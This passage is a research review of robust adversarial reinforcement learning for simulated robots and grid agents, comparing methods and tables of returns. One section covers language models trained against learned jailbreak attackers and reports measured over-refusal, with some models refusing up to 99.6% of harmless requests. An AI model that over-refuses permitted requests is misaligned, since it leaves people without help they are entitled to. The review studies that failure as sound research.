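The agent's choice a and the adversary's choice b appear in separate terms, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice. It can always do as well as possible with a fixed action in each state. The adversary still affects behavior through v, which is low in places like the edge of a cliff.

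Blending puts both choices into the same term. For example, suppose a driver has to swerve around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), the reward is the distance from the center, and η is 0.5. If the driver always steers hard right, the adversary steers hard left, the car hits the obstacle, and the reward is zero. The adversary can cancel any other fixed choice in the same way. A driver who tosses a coin between hard left and hard right gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever the adversary does, if the adversary can't see how the coin lands.

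Tessler and colleagues trained both players with a version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policies choose one fixed action per state. Their agents therefore couldn't randomize, even in the blended version, where the theory sometimes requires it. They tuned the settings on Hopper, chose η = 0.1, and used the same settings in the other tasks. They tested the agents without an adversary, by changing the robot's mass or replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones.

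In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, including when nothing disturbed the agent. On InvertedPendulum, however, the takeover agent did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

They also investigated why undisturbed returns had improved. The adversary's interventions may have made the agent try actions it would otherwise have missed. Consistent with this, takeover agents beat the baseline even when the usual random exploration was switched off. In another experiment, the agent acted alone while collecting experience but still learned as if an adversary might interfere. The blended version kept most of its gain, so the gain came mainly from the changed objective. The takeover version also needed the actual interference.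 At least in that case, part of the benefit came from more varied practice, which an agent could perhaps get without an opponent.

Tessler and colleagues report returns and don't describe how their agents moved.

### Looking for the worst action without training an adversary

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, drop the second learner. Their adversary may add a shift δ of size at most ε to each action. To evaluate the agent's policy, they train a network to satisfy

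Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent would take there. This is much like a backup in a robust Markov decision process, with nature choosing the shift. The program finds a harmful δ by following the slope of Q downhill, so it needs no extra practice in the simulator. It does need more computing time, about two to three times as much for the same number of training steps.

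The agent then learns from two weighted estimates of its return, one with the worst shifts and one with none. Agents did better under mild disturbances when the undisturbed estimate had more weight, and better under strong ones when the worst-case estimate did.

Nie and colleagues compared this method with Tessler's and with TD3, an improved form of DDPG that does not account for an adversary. The strongest attack in their tests searched for the shift that would do the most damage over the rest of the run. Each table cell gives the undisturbed return, then the return under this attack. For Tessler's method, the table shows the better result of the takeover and blended versions.

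| Task | TD3 | Tessler's method | Nie's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2D | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Tessler's method looks far worse here than in the original experiments, partly because TD3 is a harder baseline to beat than DDPG. In Walker2D and Hopper, the agents gave up some undisturbed return but did better than TD3 under attack, which is the tradeoff robust training is supposed to make. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, they lost most of their undisturbed return and also did worse than TD3 under attack. These agents seem to have learned the task badly rather than become overcautious, since they gained no protection against this attack in exchange for the lost return.

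Nie's method had the highest return in every task, both undisturbed and under attack. This is a second case, after RARL, in which preparing for an adversary came with a higher undisturbed return.

### An adversary that falsifies observations

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA follows the same loop as RARL, but its adversary falsifies the agent's observations instead of applying forces.

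Zhang and colleagues first tested how much such an adversary could harm agents that had never trained against one. Earlier attacks had made simulated robots stall and earn a small positive return. The learned adversary made Ant and HalfCheetah run backward. Ant's average return fell from 5687 without interference to −872, and HalfCheetah's fell from 7117 to −660.

The defense depends on memory, as a small grid example shows. An agent has to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary may report any of the four neighboring cells in place of the true one. The policy that is best without an adversary repeatedly walks into a trap. The program stored the exact value of every cell, so a badly fitted neural network didn't cause the failure. An agent that relies on a single reading has to act the same way in every cell that could have produced it, even if those cells require different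 moves. If the agent remembers its earlier readings and moves, it can rule out some of those cells. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight internal memory states that earned nearly the maximum reward against the same adversary.

Larger tasks are too complex for such a calculation, so ATLA uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and task and reported the one with median robustness, a stricter standard than RARL's best of 50. In each cell below, the first number is the reported agent's undisturbed return, and the second is its lowest average return against any of the hundreds of adversaries it faced.

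| Task | Ordinary, no memory | Ordinary, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3060 / 784 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 |
| Walker2D | 4472 / 1086 | 2785 / 1259 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 5696 / −513 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 5609 / −886 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 |

Memory did little for agents trained without an adversary, which never had to handle false readings in training. ATLA agents with memory did better than those without it in all four tasks, both with and without an attack.

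ATLA lowered the undisturbed return of agents without memory in every task, including by 30% in Walker2D and 24% in HalfCheetah. Among LSTM agents, which have memory, those trained with ATLA earned a higher undisturbed return than ordinary ones in three tasks and almost as high a return in Ant. In those three tasks, however, the ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps and the ordinary ones for 2 million, so the longer training may explain some of the gain.

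The Ant agent remained vulnerable even with memory. Its state contains 111 numbers, which gives the adversary many small ways to mislead the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for policies whose actions change sharply when an observation changes slightly. This raised Ant's return under attack from 716 to 3765 and HalfCheetah's from 2485 to 4806. The penalty and the memory address separate weaknesses, since a network that doesn't overreact to small input changes may still lack the information to tell where it is.

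Returns again don't show how the robust agents moved. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) offers some direct evidence by comparing the last five frames of HalfCheetah runs by an ordinary agent and by agents trained with two other robust methods, A3B and WocaR. The two robust agents moved in much the same way, and both were visibly more stable than the ordinary one. The ordinary agent's gait appeared to exploit quirks of the physics simulator, and an adversary could exploit that gait.

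The comparison is admittedly subjective and covers very few frames, but it suggests another way to interpret the scores measured without disturbances. If an ordinary HalfCheetah agent earns part of its return from movements that only work in the simulator, an agent that avoids those movements will score lower there without being overcautious. Running both agents on a physical robot would show how much of the difference remains outside the simulator.

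## Overcaution and how it has been measured

Researchers often call a robust agent conservative when it scores lower than a standard agent in ordinary conditions, but caution is only one possible cause of a lower score. The agent may have learned the task badly or, like the steadier HalfCheetah agents, given up movements that only work in a simulator. Researchers also use "conservative" in three ways, which adds to the confusion.

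### What "conservative" can mean

Overcaution can mean that an agent's value estimates are pessimistic, falling below the return it actually gets. It can also mean a loss of return in ordinary conditions, or visibly timid behavior such as slowing down, taking a detour or standing still.

The delivery robot in the yard shows that a planner's estimates can be pessimistic without changing the robot's route or reducing its return. Suppose the slip probability is really 0.05 and the designer allows for values up to 0.06. The planner then values the short route at 3.4 per crossing, or 34 over the discounted run, although the route is really worth 45 over the run. Because 3.4 is still more than the long route's 3, the robot takes the short route and loses nothing. If the designer allows for values up to 0.10, the robot takes the long route, a detour that an observer could see, and earns 30 instead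 of 45.

Lost return and timid behavior can occur separately. In the pendulum task, an agent that barely moves its cart can still earn the full 1,000 points if the pole stays up. A walking robot with a fast but clumsy gait may earn very little without being timid.

Most of the evidence on overcaution consists of returns. Pinto, Tessler, Nie and their colleagues didn't describe how their robust agents moved, and Goyal and Grand-Clement called their factor model less conservative on the basis of scores alone. Morimoto and Doya did describe behavior. Their robust agent was slower than the standard agent to swing up the ordinary pendulum, but it could also handle a heavier one that the standard agent could not. The slumping robot that Wu and colleagues saw was probably failing to walk because its adversary was too strong, although it looked even more cautious than Morimoto and Doya's agent.

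One test of caution is whether it improves the agent's worst-case return. If max-min training succeeds, no ordinary agent can have a higher worst-case return over the same set of conditions. A robust agent with a lower average return and a higher worst-case return than an ordinary agent may be cautious. If both are lower, the robust agent was probably trained badly or trained against a different danger from the one in the test.

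### Average and worst-case returns of simulated robots

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) provide the figures for such a test in *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite). In each of five tasks, they varied three physical quantities, such as friction and torso mass, over a grid of values and recorded each agent's lowest and average returns across the grid. They trained ten agents per task with each method, for 5 million steps.

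All five methods used TD3 as their learning algorithm. Plain TD3 trained only in the nominal model. Domain randomization drew new masses and friction for each run. RARL and the blended version of Tessler's method trained against adversaries that could change their interference at every step.

The fifth method, M2TD3, comes from Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*. Its adversary is a short list of candidate settings, ω₁ to ω_N. Each candidate is a complete choice of masses and friction that would stay fixed for a whole run. The agent's objective is to

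maximize over π the minimum over k of J(π, ω_k).

A neural network learns to estimate the return for any state, action and settings. At each update, the program uses this network to find the candidate settings under which the agent would do worst. It then adjusts the policy to do better under those settings, and the settings to make the policy do worse.

The list has several candidates because a single one can get stuck. If it settles on a heavy robot, the agent learns to move a heavy body and may fail with a light one, which the program never tries. To keep the list varied, the program substitutes a random candidate for any that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst.

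The table gives the worst-case return and then the average return for four of the tasks. In the fifth, where a humanoid has to stand up, returns varied too much between agents to rank the methods with confidence.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 / 2600 | −546 / 2351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2965 |
| Domain randomization | 20 / 7501 | 2211 / 6170 | 245 / 1688 | 1318 / 4611 |
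| RARL | 960 / 4651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2493 |
| M2TD3 | 2323 / 5577 | 2032 / 4001 | 274 / 1193 | 2214 / 4311 |
| Tessler's method, blended | −745 / 4198 | −819 / 1389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1501 |

Zouitine and colleagues also rescaled the results so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 in every task. Across the five tasks, domain randomization scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average. RARL scored 0.33 and −0.30, and Tessler's method scored −0.58 on both measures.

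M2TD3 beat plain TD3 in both average and worst-case return on every task, so it wasn't overcautious by that standard. Compared with domain randomization, its average return in Walker2D was 300 points lower but its worst-case return was 896 points higher, which would be a worthwhile tradeoff if failure were serious. In Hopper, it lost 495 points on average and gained 29 in the worst case, which is much less than the variation between agents. In HalfCheetah, it did slightly worse than domain randomization in the worst case and much worse on average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that training a "conservative value function" is unnecessary there because the robot's body is already stable. They use "conservative" to describe the agent's estimates, and they report neither those estimates nor the robots' gaits.

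RARL looks overcautious compared with TD3 in three of the four tasks. In Hopper, for example, it raised the worst case by 101 points and lowered the average by 457. But domain randomization beat RARL on both measures in those three tasks, so an agent could get the same protection without lowering its average as much. In HalfCheetah, RARL's agents may not have learned to run at all. They averaged −74 against the adversaries they had trained with, which suggests little or no forward progress. In Ant, the fourth task, RARL had a higher worst case and a lower average than domain randomization, as one would expect of a more cautious agent.

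Tessler's method did worse than TD3 on both measures in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, so caution doesn't explain its scores. Bad training doesn't seem to explain them either. Against their own adversaries, these agents averaged 10,990 in HalfCheetah and 3,140 in Hopper, so they had clearly learned to move. They had trained against adversaries that tampered with their actions, whereas the test changed their bodies and the floor.

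These averages don't measure the return lost in ordinary conditions, because the test ranges are so wide. Ant's torso has a mass of 0.33 in the nominal model and up to 3.0 in the test. Hopper's nominal torso mass of 3.53 lies outside its test range. Zouitine and colleagues see RARL's averages as an example of robust training that produces impractical policies. Their worry is reasonable if the real robot's parameters could fall anywhere in these ranges. But the averages don't show that RARL's agents gave up return in the nominal model, where Pinto and colleagues had found little or no loss.

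### Small changes and large ones

In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the robust methods' lead over standard methods was larger under the mildest changes (10.3 points) than under the most severe (5.1). If protection usually reduced performance in mild conditions, robust agents would instead do worse than standard agents there and overtake them as conditions got worse.

Some of that lead came from advantages unrelated to robustness. The robust methods often used better underlying algorithms than the standard group as a whole, and some trained for longer. ATLA, for example, trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm it builds on trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own underlying algorithm where they could. Methods that alter the simulator during training (RARL and domain randomization) gained 6.6 points. Methods that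 keep interacting with the simulator but change how the agent learns gained 5.5. Among methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, the gains ranged from −0.1 to 3.8.

RARL's share of the 6.6 points is unclear because its separate results appear only as graphs. Domain randomization also had an advantage under the mildest changes in the three walking and hopping tasks. Those tests raised or lowered gravity, body size or motor strength by 10%, exactly the range domain randomization had covered in training.

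Another of their experiments shows that agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in caution. Two simulated robot arms learned to open a drawer, one trained with domain randomization and the other with SPiDR, which adds a penalty for actions whose safety is uncertain. Both succeeded about 99.6% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, but the SPiDR arm stayed within a set budget for straining its joints in 84% of runs, while the other arm never did.

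### Pessimism in learning and pessimism in acting

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, come closer to observing timid behavior and trace it to one part of the method. Their agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. It gains 10 points for reaching the gold, loses 10 for reaching the bomb, and loses 1 for each step that reaches neither. A run ends when the agent reaches the gold or the bomb, or after 1,000 steps. An adversary can report the agent's position as either its true cell or one next to it.

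The agent keeps a list M of the cells it might be in, given its past readings and moves. Let Q(m, a) be the estimated return for move a in cell m. The worst-case rule is to choose the move that

maximizes over a the minimum over m in M of Q(m, a).

Sun and Zheng introduced this approach in 2024, using worst-case reasoning both to learn the values and to choose moves. In the new study, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two uses. They trained one group of agents with pessimistic updates and another with ordinary ones, both under attack. They then had each group act by the worst-case rule and by a greedy rule, which treats the reported cell as correct and picks the move with the highest value there.

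The table gives average returns over 500 random seeds. The fourth column uses adversaries trained against the same combination of learning and acting. The last column gives each agent's lowest return across 22 conditions (21 with an adversary and one without).

| How the agent learned | How it acted | No adversary | Matched adversaries | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
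| Pessimistic updates | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic updates | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Ordinary updates, under attack | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary updates, under attack | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

When there was no adversary, acting by the worst-case rule lowered returns by about 700 points, whichever way the agent had learned. Pessimistic learning did much less harm, and in this grid it did not by itself make a typical agent overcautious. When agents with pessimistic values acted greedily, their median return was 7.09, close to that of standard Q-learning, although a few did badly enough to pull the average down to −15.

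The caution did protect the agents. In the last column, the worst-case rule gave a better result than the greedy rule for 89.6% of seeds among agents with pessimistic values and 76.4% among those with ordinary values.

In a closer look at 50 seeds, 69.7% of runs by the fully pessimistic agents reached the 1,000-step limit with no adversary present. The grid has only 25 cells and agents can't wait in place, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps without reaching the gold or the bomb must be going back and forth over the same cells or pushing against a wall. Venkatesh and colleagues recorded the length of the runs but don't describe the paths, so it is unknown which of these happened.

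These agents behaved this way because they couldn't tell that no adversary was there. Even with accurate readings, an agent had an average of 3.6 cells to consider, and on such a small map some of those cells were often next to the bomb. Under attack, the average fell to 2.5 cells, perhaps because a false reading fits fewer of the cells already on the list. Of the 500 fully pessimistic agents, 268 did worse with no adversary than against any of the 21 adversaries.

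Overcaution reduced returns much less in two other tasks. On a continuous version of the grid, the fully pessimistic agents averaged 3.7 with no adversary when they acted by the worst-case rule and 4.5 when they acted greedily. Against one matched adversary, they averaged 2.0 under the worst-case rule, while standard agents averaged −20.8. In CartPole, which is similar to the pendulum task, the fully pessimistic agents all earned the maximum of 500 under the worst-case rule with no adversary, as the standard agents did. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the first grid was too small for errors of a whole cell, but they haven't tested a larger one. The small loss on the continuous grid may depend on the details of training. In a preliminary trial with three seeds and the same error size, agents using the worst-case rule averaged −3.1 with no adversary, while standard agents averaged 4.5.

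On the continuous grid, agents that had no memory and had to consider every position near the latest reading averaged −0.6 with no adversary and −26.0 against the matched one. Both averages were worse than standard Q-learning's, so the agents' pessimism did not protect them against the adversary.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing to answer is a language model's equivalent of standing still. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some now train them against a learned attacker that writes requests designed to get harmful answers. The model under attack is called the defender. If training makes the defender too cautious, it also refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

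Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, begin with a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. A judge scores each of the defender's answers from −1 to 1. Harmful answers score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero. The researchers prove that a defender at equilibrium never gives an answer that scores below zero, because the attacker would exploit any such answer and the defender could do better by refusing.

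Refusing is like taking the long route in the yard, because the result doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The defender also gains nothing in this game by answering harmless requests. If some requests have no better-scoring response than refusal, an attacker that wants the lowest score will send only those, so a defender that refuses everything will score as well as any other.

Liu and colleagues penalize over-refusal in their training method, Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Half of the requests they start from are harmless. The defender gains reward for answering a harmless request and loses reward for refusing it, and the reverse holds for harmful requests. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it can also gain reward by getting the defender to refuse harmless requests.

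The table shows how four models changed with this training. The figures come from WildJailbreak, a test set with disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 0.8% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% |
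| Llama-3.1-8B, earlier safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 0.8% → 19.4% |

Every model became safer but refused more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The increase was small for the first three models, and they refused slightly less often than before on XSTest, another set of harmless requests. The fourth model almost never refused at first but ended up refusing nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

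Training against a learned attacker also protected the model better than training on a fixed set of attacks. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 51.4% of harmful requests if it had trained on fixed attacks and 27.2% if it had trained against a learned attacker. It also refused more harmless requests after training against the learned attacker (4.5%, compared with 1.7%), as one would expect from a more cautious defender.

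The refusal rewards didn't always prevent overcaution. Self-RedTeam normally lets the model reason in private before it answers. Without that step, the two Llama models refused 47.2% and 53.0% of the harmless requests under the same rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute the much lower rates in the table to private reasoning. But the full method also trains the model to imitate good answers it gave before the game began, so private reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

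Latent adversarial training can cause severe over-refusal. This method trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but after training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 44.8%.

Refusal rates also don't always reflect a loss of quality. In a general test, judges preferred Qwen2.5-14B's answers to GPT-4o's 36.9% of the time. After training against a learned attacker, this fell to 21.0%, although the model still answered over 95% of harmless requests. It fell almost as far, to 22.5%, after training on fixed attacks, so the learned attacker wasn't the main cause. Adding the imitation training raised it to 38.1%.

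*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards answers that are detailed and fit the request, so a defender that refuses everything loses this reward. The next table compares defenders that all started as Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is a 2025 method by Paulus and colleagues that also trains two models against each other.

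| Defender's training | Complied with harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Refused harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | Refused harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 85.9% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more often. On WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 11.2%. The stronger opponent may have made the defender more cautious, but the comparison had only one defender per attacker, so chance could account for some of the difference.

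The helpfulness reward probably held refusals down, though Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this directly by removing the reward. They removed three other parts of the method in turn, including the attacker's head start in training. Each removal made the defender less safe on average but left its refusals on XSTest about the same.

OpenAI applies a similar principle to models that carry out tasks with tools. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the defender earns reward both for resisting an attack and for completing its assigned task, so it can't earn the full reward by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious.

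Over-refusal is also hard to compare between papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their figures for Self-RedTeam from the AdvGame paper, which reports a refusal rate of 17.2% on the harmless requests in XSTest. Liu and colleagues report 4.0% for their own defender, trained from the same Qwen model. Neither paper explains this 13-point gap, which is larger than the difference between the two AdvGRPO defenders on either set of harmless requests.

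## Limiting the adversary to reduce overcaution

The chatbot developers reduced overcaution by changing the defender's reward so that refusing everything was no longer a good strategy. Researchers who work with simulated robots often change the adversary instead. They slow it down, penalize it for using force, prevent it from setting impossible tasks, or keep it weak until the agent has learned something. The agent then doesn't practice against anything the adversary can no longer do.

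### What an unrestrained adversary does to training

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained Hopper against an adversary that could twist each of its joints at every step. The adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over the first 300 rounds. At full strength it could make the task impossible, and the agent's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

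Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. For example, one well-timed push can topple a balanced pole, whereas a controller has to respond correctly in every state to keep it up. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, saw three kinds of failure when they trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes. Some agents became too conservative, and some failed early and never recovered. Others adapted to an adversary that always pushed as hard as it could, and then handled other disturbances badly.

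Training can break down even when both players compute every update exactly. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a system simple enough to follow by hand. Let x be the system's distance from its target. The agent pushes back with strength k, the adversary pushes outward with strength l, and after each step the distance becomes

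(2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15l) x.

The system is stable if the number in parentheses lies between −1 and 1. Each step costs the agent

(1 + k² − 2.07l²) x²,

and the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. The last term is a price on force, as in H-infinity control. At equilibrium, k is about 5.5 and l about 0.9.

Suppose the agent starts with k = 4.6. With no adversary, each step shrinks the distance to 63% of what it was. RARL then freezes the agent and trains the adversary, which does better the higher it raises l. Once l passes about 2.5, the distance grows at every step. The total cost then has no finite value, and learning can't continue.

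Starting with a stronger agent doesn't always help. With k = 6.6, the agent can withstand the worst disturbance. The adversary's best response is l = −2.56, which makes the agent overshoot. RARL then freezes the adversary and trains the agent. The frozen adversary is penalized 13.6x² per step for its force, and the agent receives that amount as reward. If the agent lowers k below about 3.5, this reward exceeds its own penalties, and its total reward increases the further the system strays. Its updates therefore weaken its control until the system becomes unstable.

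Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule avoids both failures. After every small update to the agent, the program trains the adversary until it reaches its best reply. The agent must also start with a policy that is already stable against the worst disturbance. One can check that condition in a linear system, but RARL normally starts from random networks.

### Making the adversary change things slowly

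An adversary that picks new physical parameters at every step can create conditions that no real machine would meet. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, give the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the pendulum can be long and heavy at one step and short and light at the next. A real rod wears or stretches gradually. They therefore limit how far the parameters can move in one step:

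‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L,

where ψ is the list of parameters. In their experiments, each parameter ran from 0 to 1 and L was 0.001 in training, so the adversary needed at least 1,000 steps to move one parameter across its range. It could no longer make the floor slippery just as a foot landed and restore the grip afterward.

Zouitine and colleagues added this limit to RARL and M2TD3 and tested both on the five tasks from their earlier benchmark. Scores are again scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. The first two columns below come from tests with fixed parameters. For the last column, they trained a new adversary against each finished agent, with the same speed limit as in training.

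| Method | Average, fixed parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Worst case, slow changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Time-constrained RARL | 1.53 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.91 | 1.02 | 2.90 |

The limit raised RARL's average from well below plain TD3's to well above it. Domain randomization still had a higher average than time-constrained RARL, but the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs. Time-constrained M2TD3 beat domain randomization in all three columns. It still leads in average return when the humanoid task, where scores varied most, is excluded.

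These totals hide a large loss of protection on Ant, the four-legged robot. The time limit raised M2TD3's average there from 1.00 to 1.60 but lowered its worst case from 1.00 to −0.06, no better than plain TD3. Domain randomization scored almost the same, at 1.65 on average and 0.06 in the worst case. A slow adversary may need a whole run to reach the worst corner of the range, so perhaps the agent spent little time there and trained much as it would have under random sampling.

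A version of M2TD3 that could see the current parameters, but trained without a limit on how fast the adversary could change them, scored only 1.39 against slow changes. With the limit it scored 3.07, so seeing the parameters can't explain most of the gain. Time-constrained agents also did better than the others when the parameters moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit. An adversary that could choose when to make these jumps would probably do more harm.

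### Charging the adversary for force

In H-infinity control, the designer has to choose the price on force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid this choice by training both players on a ratio:

J = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ ‖wₜ‖²],

where cₜ is the agent's cost at step t and wₜ is the disturbance. The agent learns to lower the ratio and the adversary to raise it. They call the method CoDRA, for cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training.

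Only the adversary's incentive changes. The agent affects the denominator only indirectly, by changing which states the adversary sees, and the method ignores that effect. Dividing by the denominator then changes the size of the agent's updates but not their direction. The adversary influences both parts of the ratio. If C is the total cost and D the total squared disturbance, a small change benefits the adversary only if

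ΔC / C > ΔD / D.

Doubling the force of every push quadruples D, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. That could happen if the extra force makes the agent fall when it would otherwise have recovered. In other cases, the adversary does better by improving the timing of its pushes.

An adversary could raise the bare ratio of cost to disturbance without limit by shrinking the disturbance toward zero, because some cost remains even with no disturbance. In their program, Lee and Lee add 1 to the values they divide by to keep them away from zero, which also weakens this incentive. They note that the ratio doesn't give the formal guarantee of H-infinity control.

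They tested CoDRA on two pendulum tasks, training 20 agents per method. For the tests, they replaced the learned adversaries with a constant sideways force or a change in the masses. The table gives average costs on the single pendulum; lower costs are better.

| Method | Undisturbed | Constant force of 6 | Worst change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
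| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA was not the best method in any column, though its gap to the best method was not statistically significant. Without disturbances, RARL's cost was no higher than plain DDPG's, so RARL showed no overcaution that a gentler adversary could remove.

The double pendulum has a second link balanced on the first, and a fall ends the run with a penalty. With no disturbance, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of plain DDPG's. Under a constant force of 4, CoDRA agents fell in 8% of runs, while agents trained by the five main alternatives fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA agents fell in 78% of runs, still the lowest rate. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17,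 compared with 1.65 for the takeover version of Tessler's method.

Lee and Lee also trained agents against random forces. At forces up to 2, these agents did better than those trained against RARL's adversary but worse than CoDRA's agents. Averaged over all nine mass combinations, their cost was not statistically distinguishable from that of CoDRA's agents. CoDRA's adversary therefore helped most clearly against outside forces, the kind of disturbance it had applied in training.

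Ma and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the same idea, giving the adversary a bonus whenever its disturbance stays below the maximum. While the agent is weak, any disturbance makes it fail, so the adversary can earn the bonus by using small ones. As the agent improves, the adversary has to give up the bonus to make it fail. The bonus alone was not enough, and most of their robust agents were both less safe and less efficient than the ordinary baseline when the car's dynamics changed. The exception combined the bonus with a training method in which each player learns against an average of the other's past behavior. That agent was safer than the baseline and only slightly less efficient.

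### Ruling out impossible conditions

A gentler adversary can still set an impossible task if doing so takes no force. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and the one on the right is locked. The agent can't see where the bowl is and is penalized if it tries to fetch the bowl and fails. Because the adversary can always choose the locked cabinet, an agent that optimizes for the worst case never tries to fetch the bowl.

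Their method, FARR, asks the designer for a threshold λ. A condition θ is feasible if the best policy for that condition earns at least λ:

max over π of J(π, θ) ≥ λ.

The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible condition. With this penalty, the adversary in the cabinet game hides the bowl in the middle cabinet, which is hard to reach but unlocked, and the agent always tries to get the bowl.

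Training for impossible conditions can also make an agent look reckless. In Lava World, an agent on a small platform searches for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and if it steps into the surrounding lava, it loses 15 points and the run ends. The adversary may put the goal in the lava. An agent trained for the worst case learned to jump straight in, because searching would only add to its losses. An agent trained with domain randomization did the same, because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR with λ = −10 ruled out goals in the lava, and its agent learned to search the platform.

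FARR also did well on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, where the adversary controlled how strong the sideways forces on the torso tended to be. Lanier and colleagues measured each agent's lowest return over the feasible conditions only. Ordinary worst-case training failed throughout. Domain randomization or regret, an objective that counts only avoidable losses, did well at some thresholds, but FARR was the most reliable. Lanier and colleagues solved all the adversarial games with the same algorithm, so the differences in results come more from the objectives than from the quality of training.

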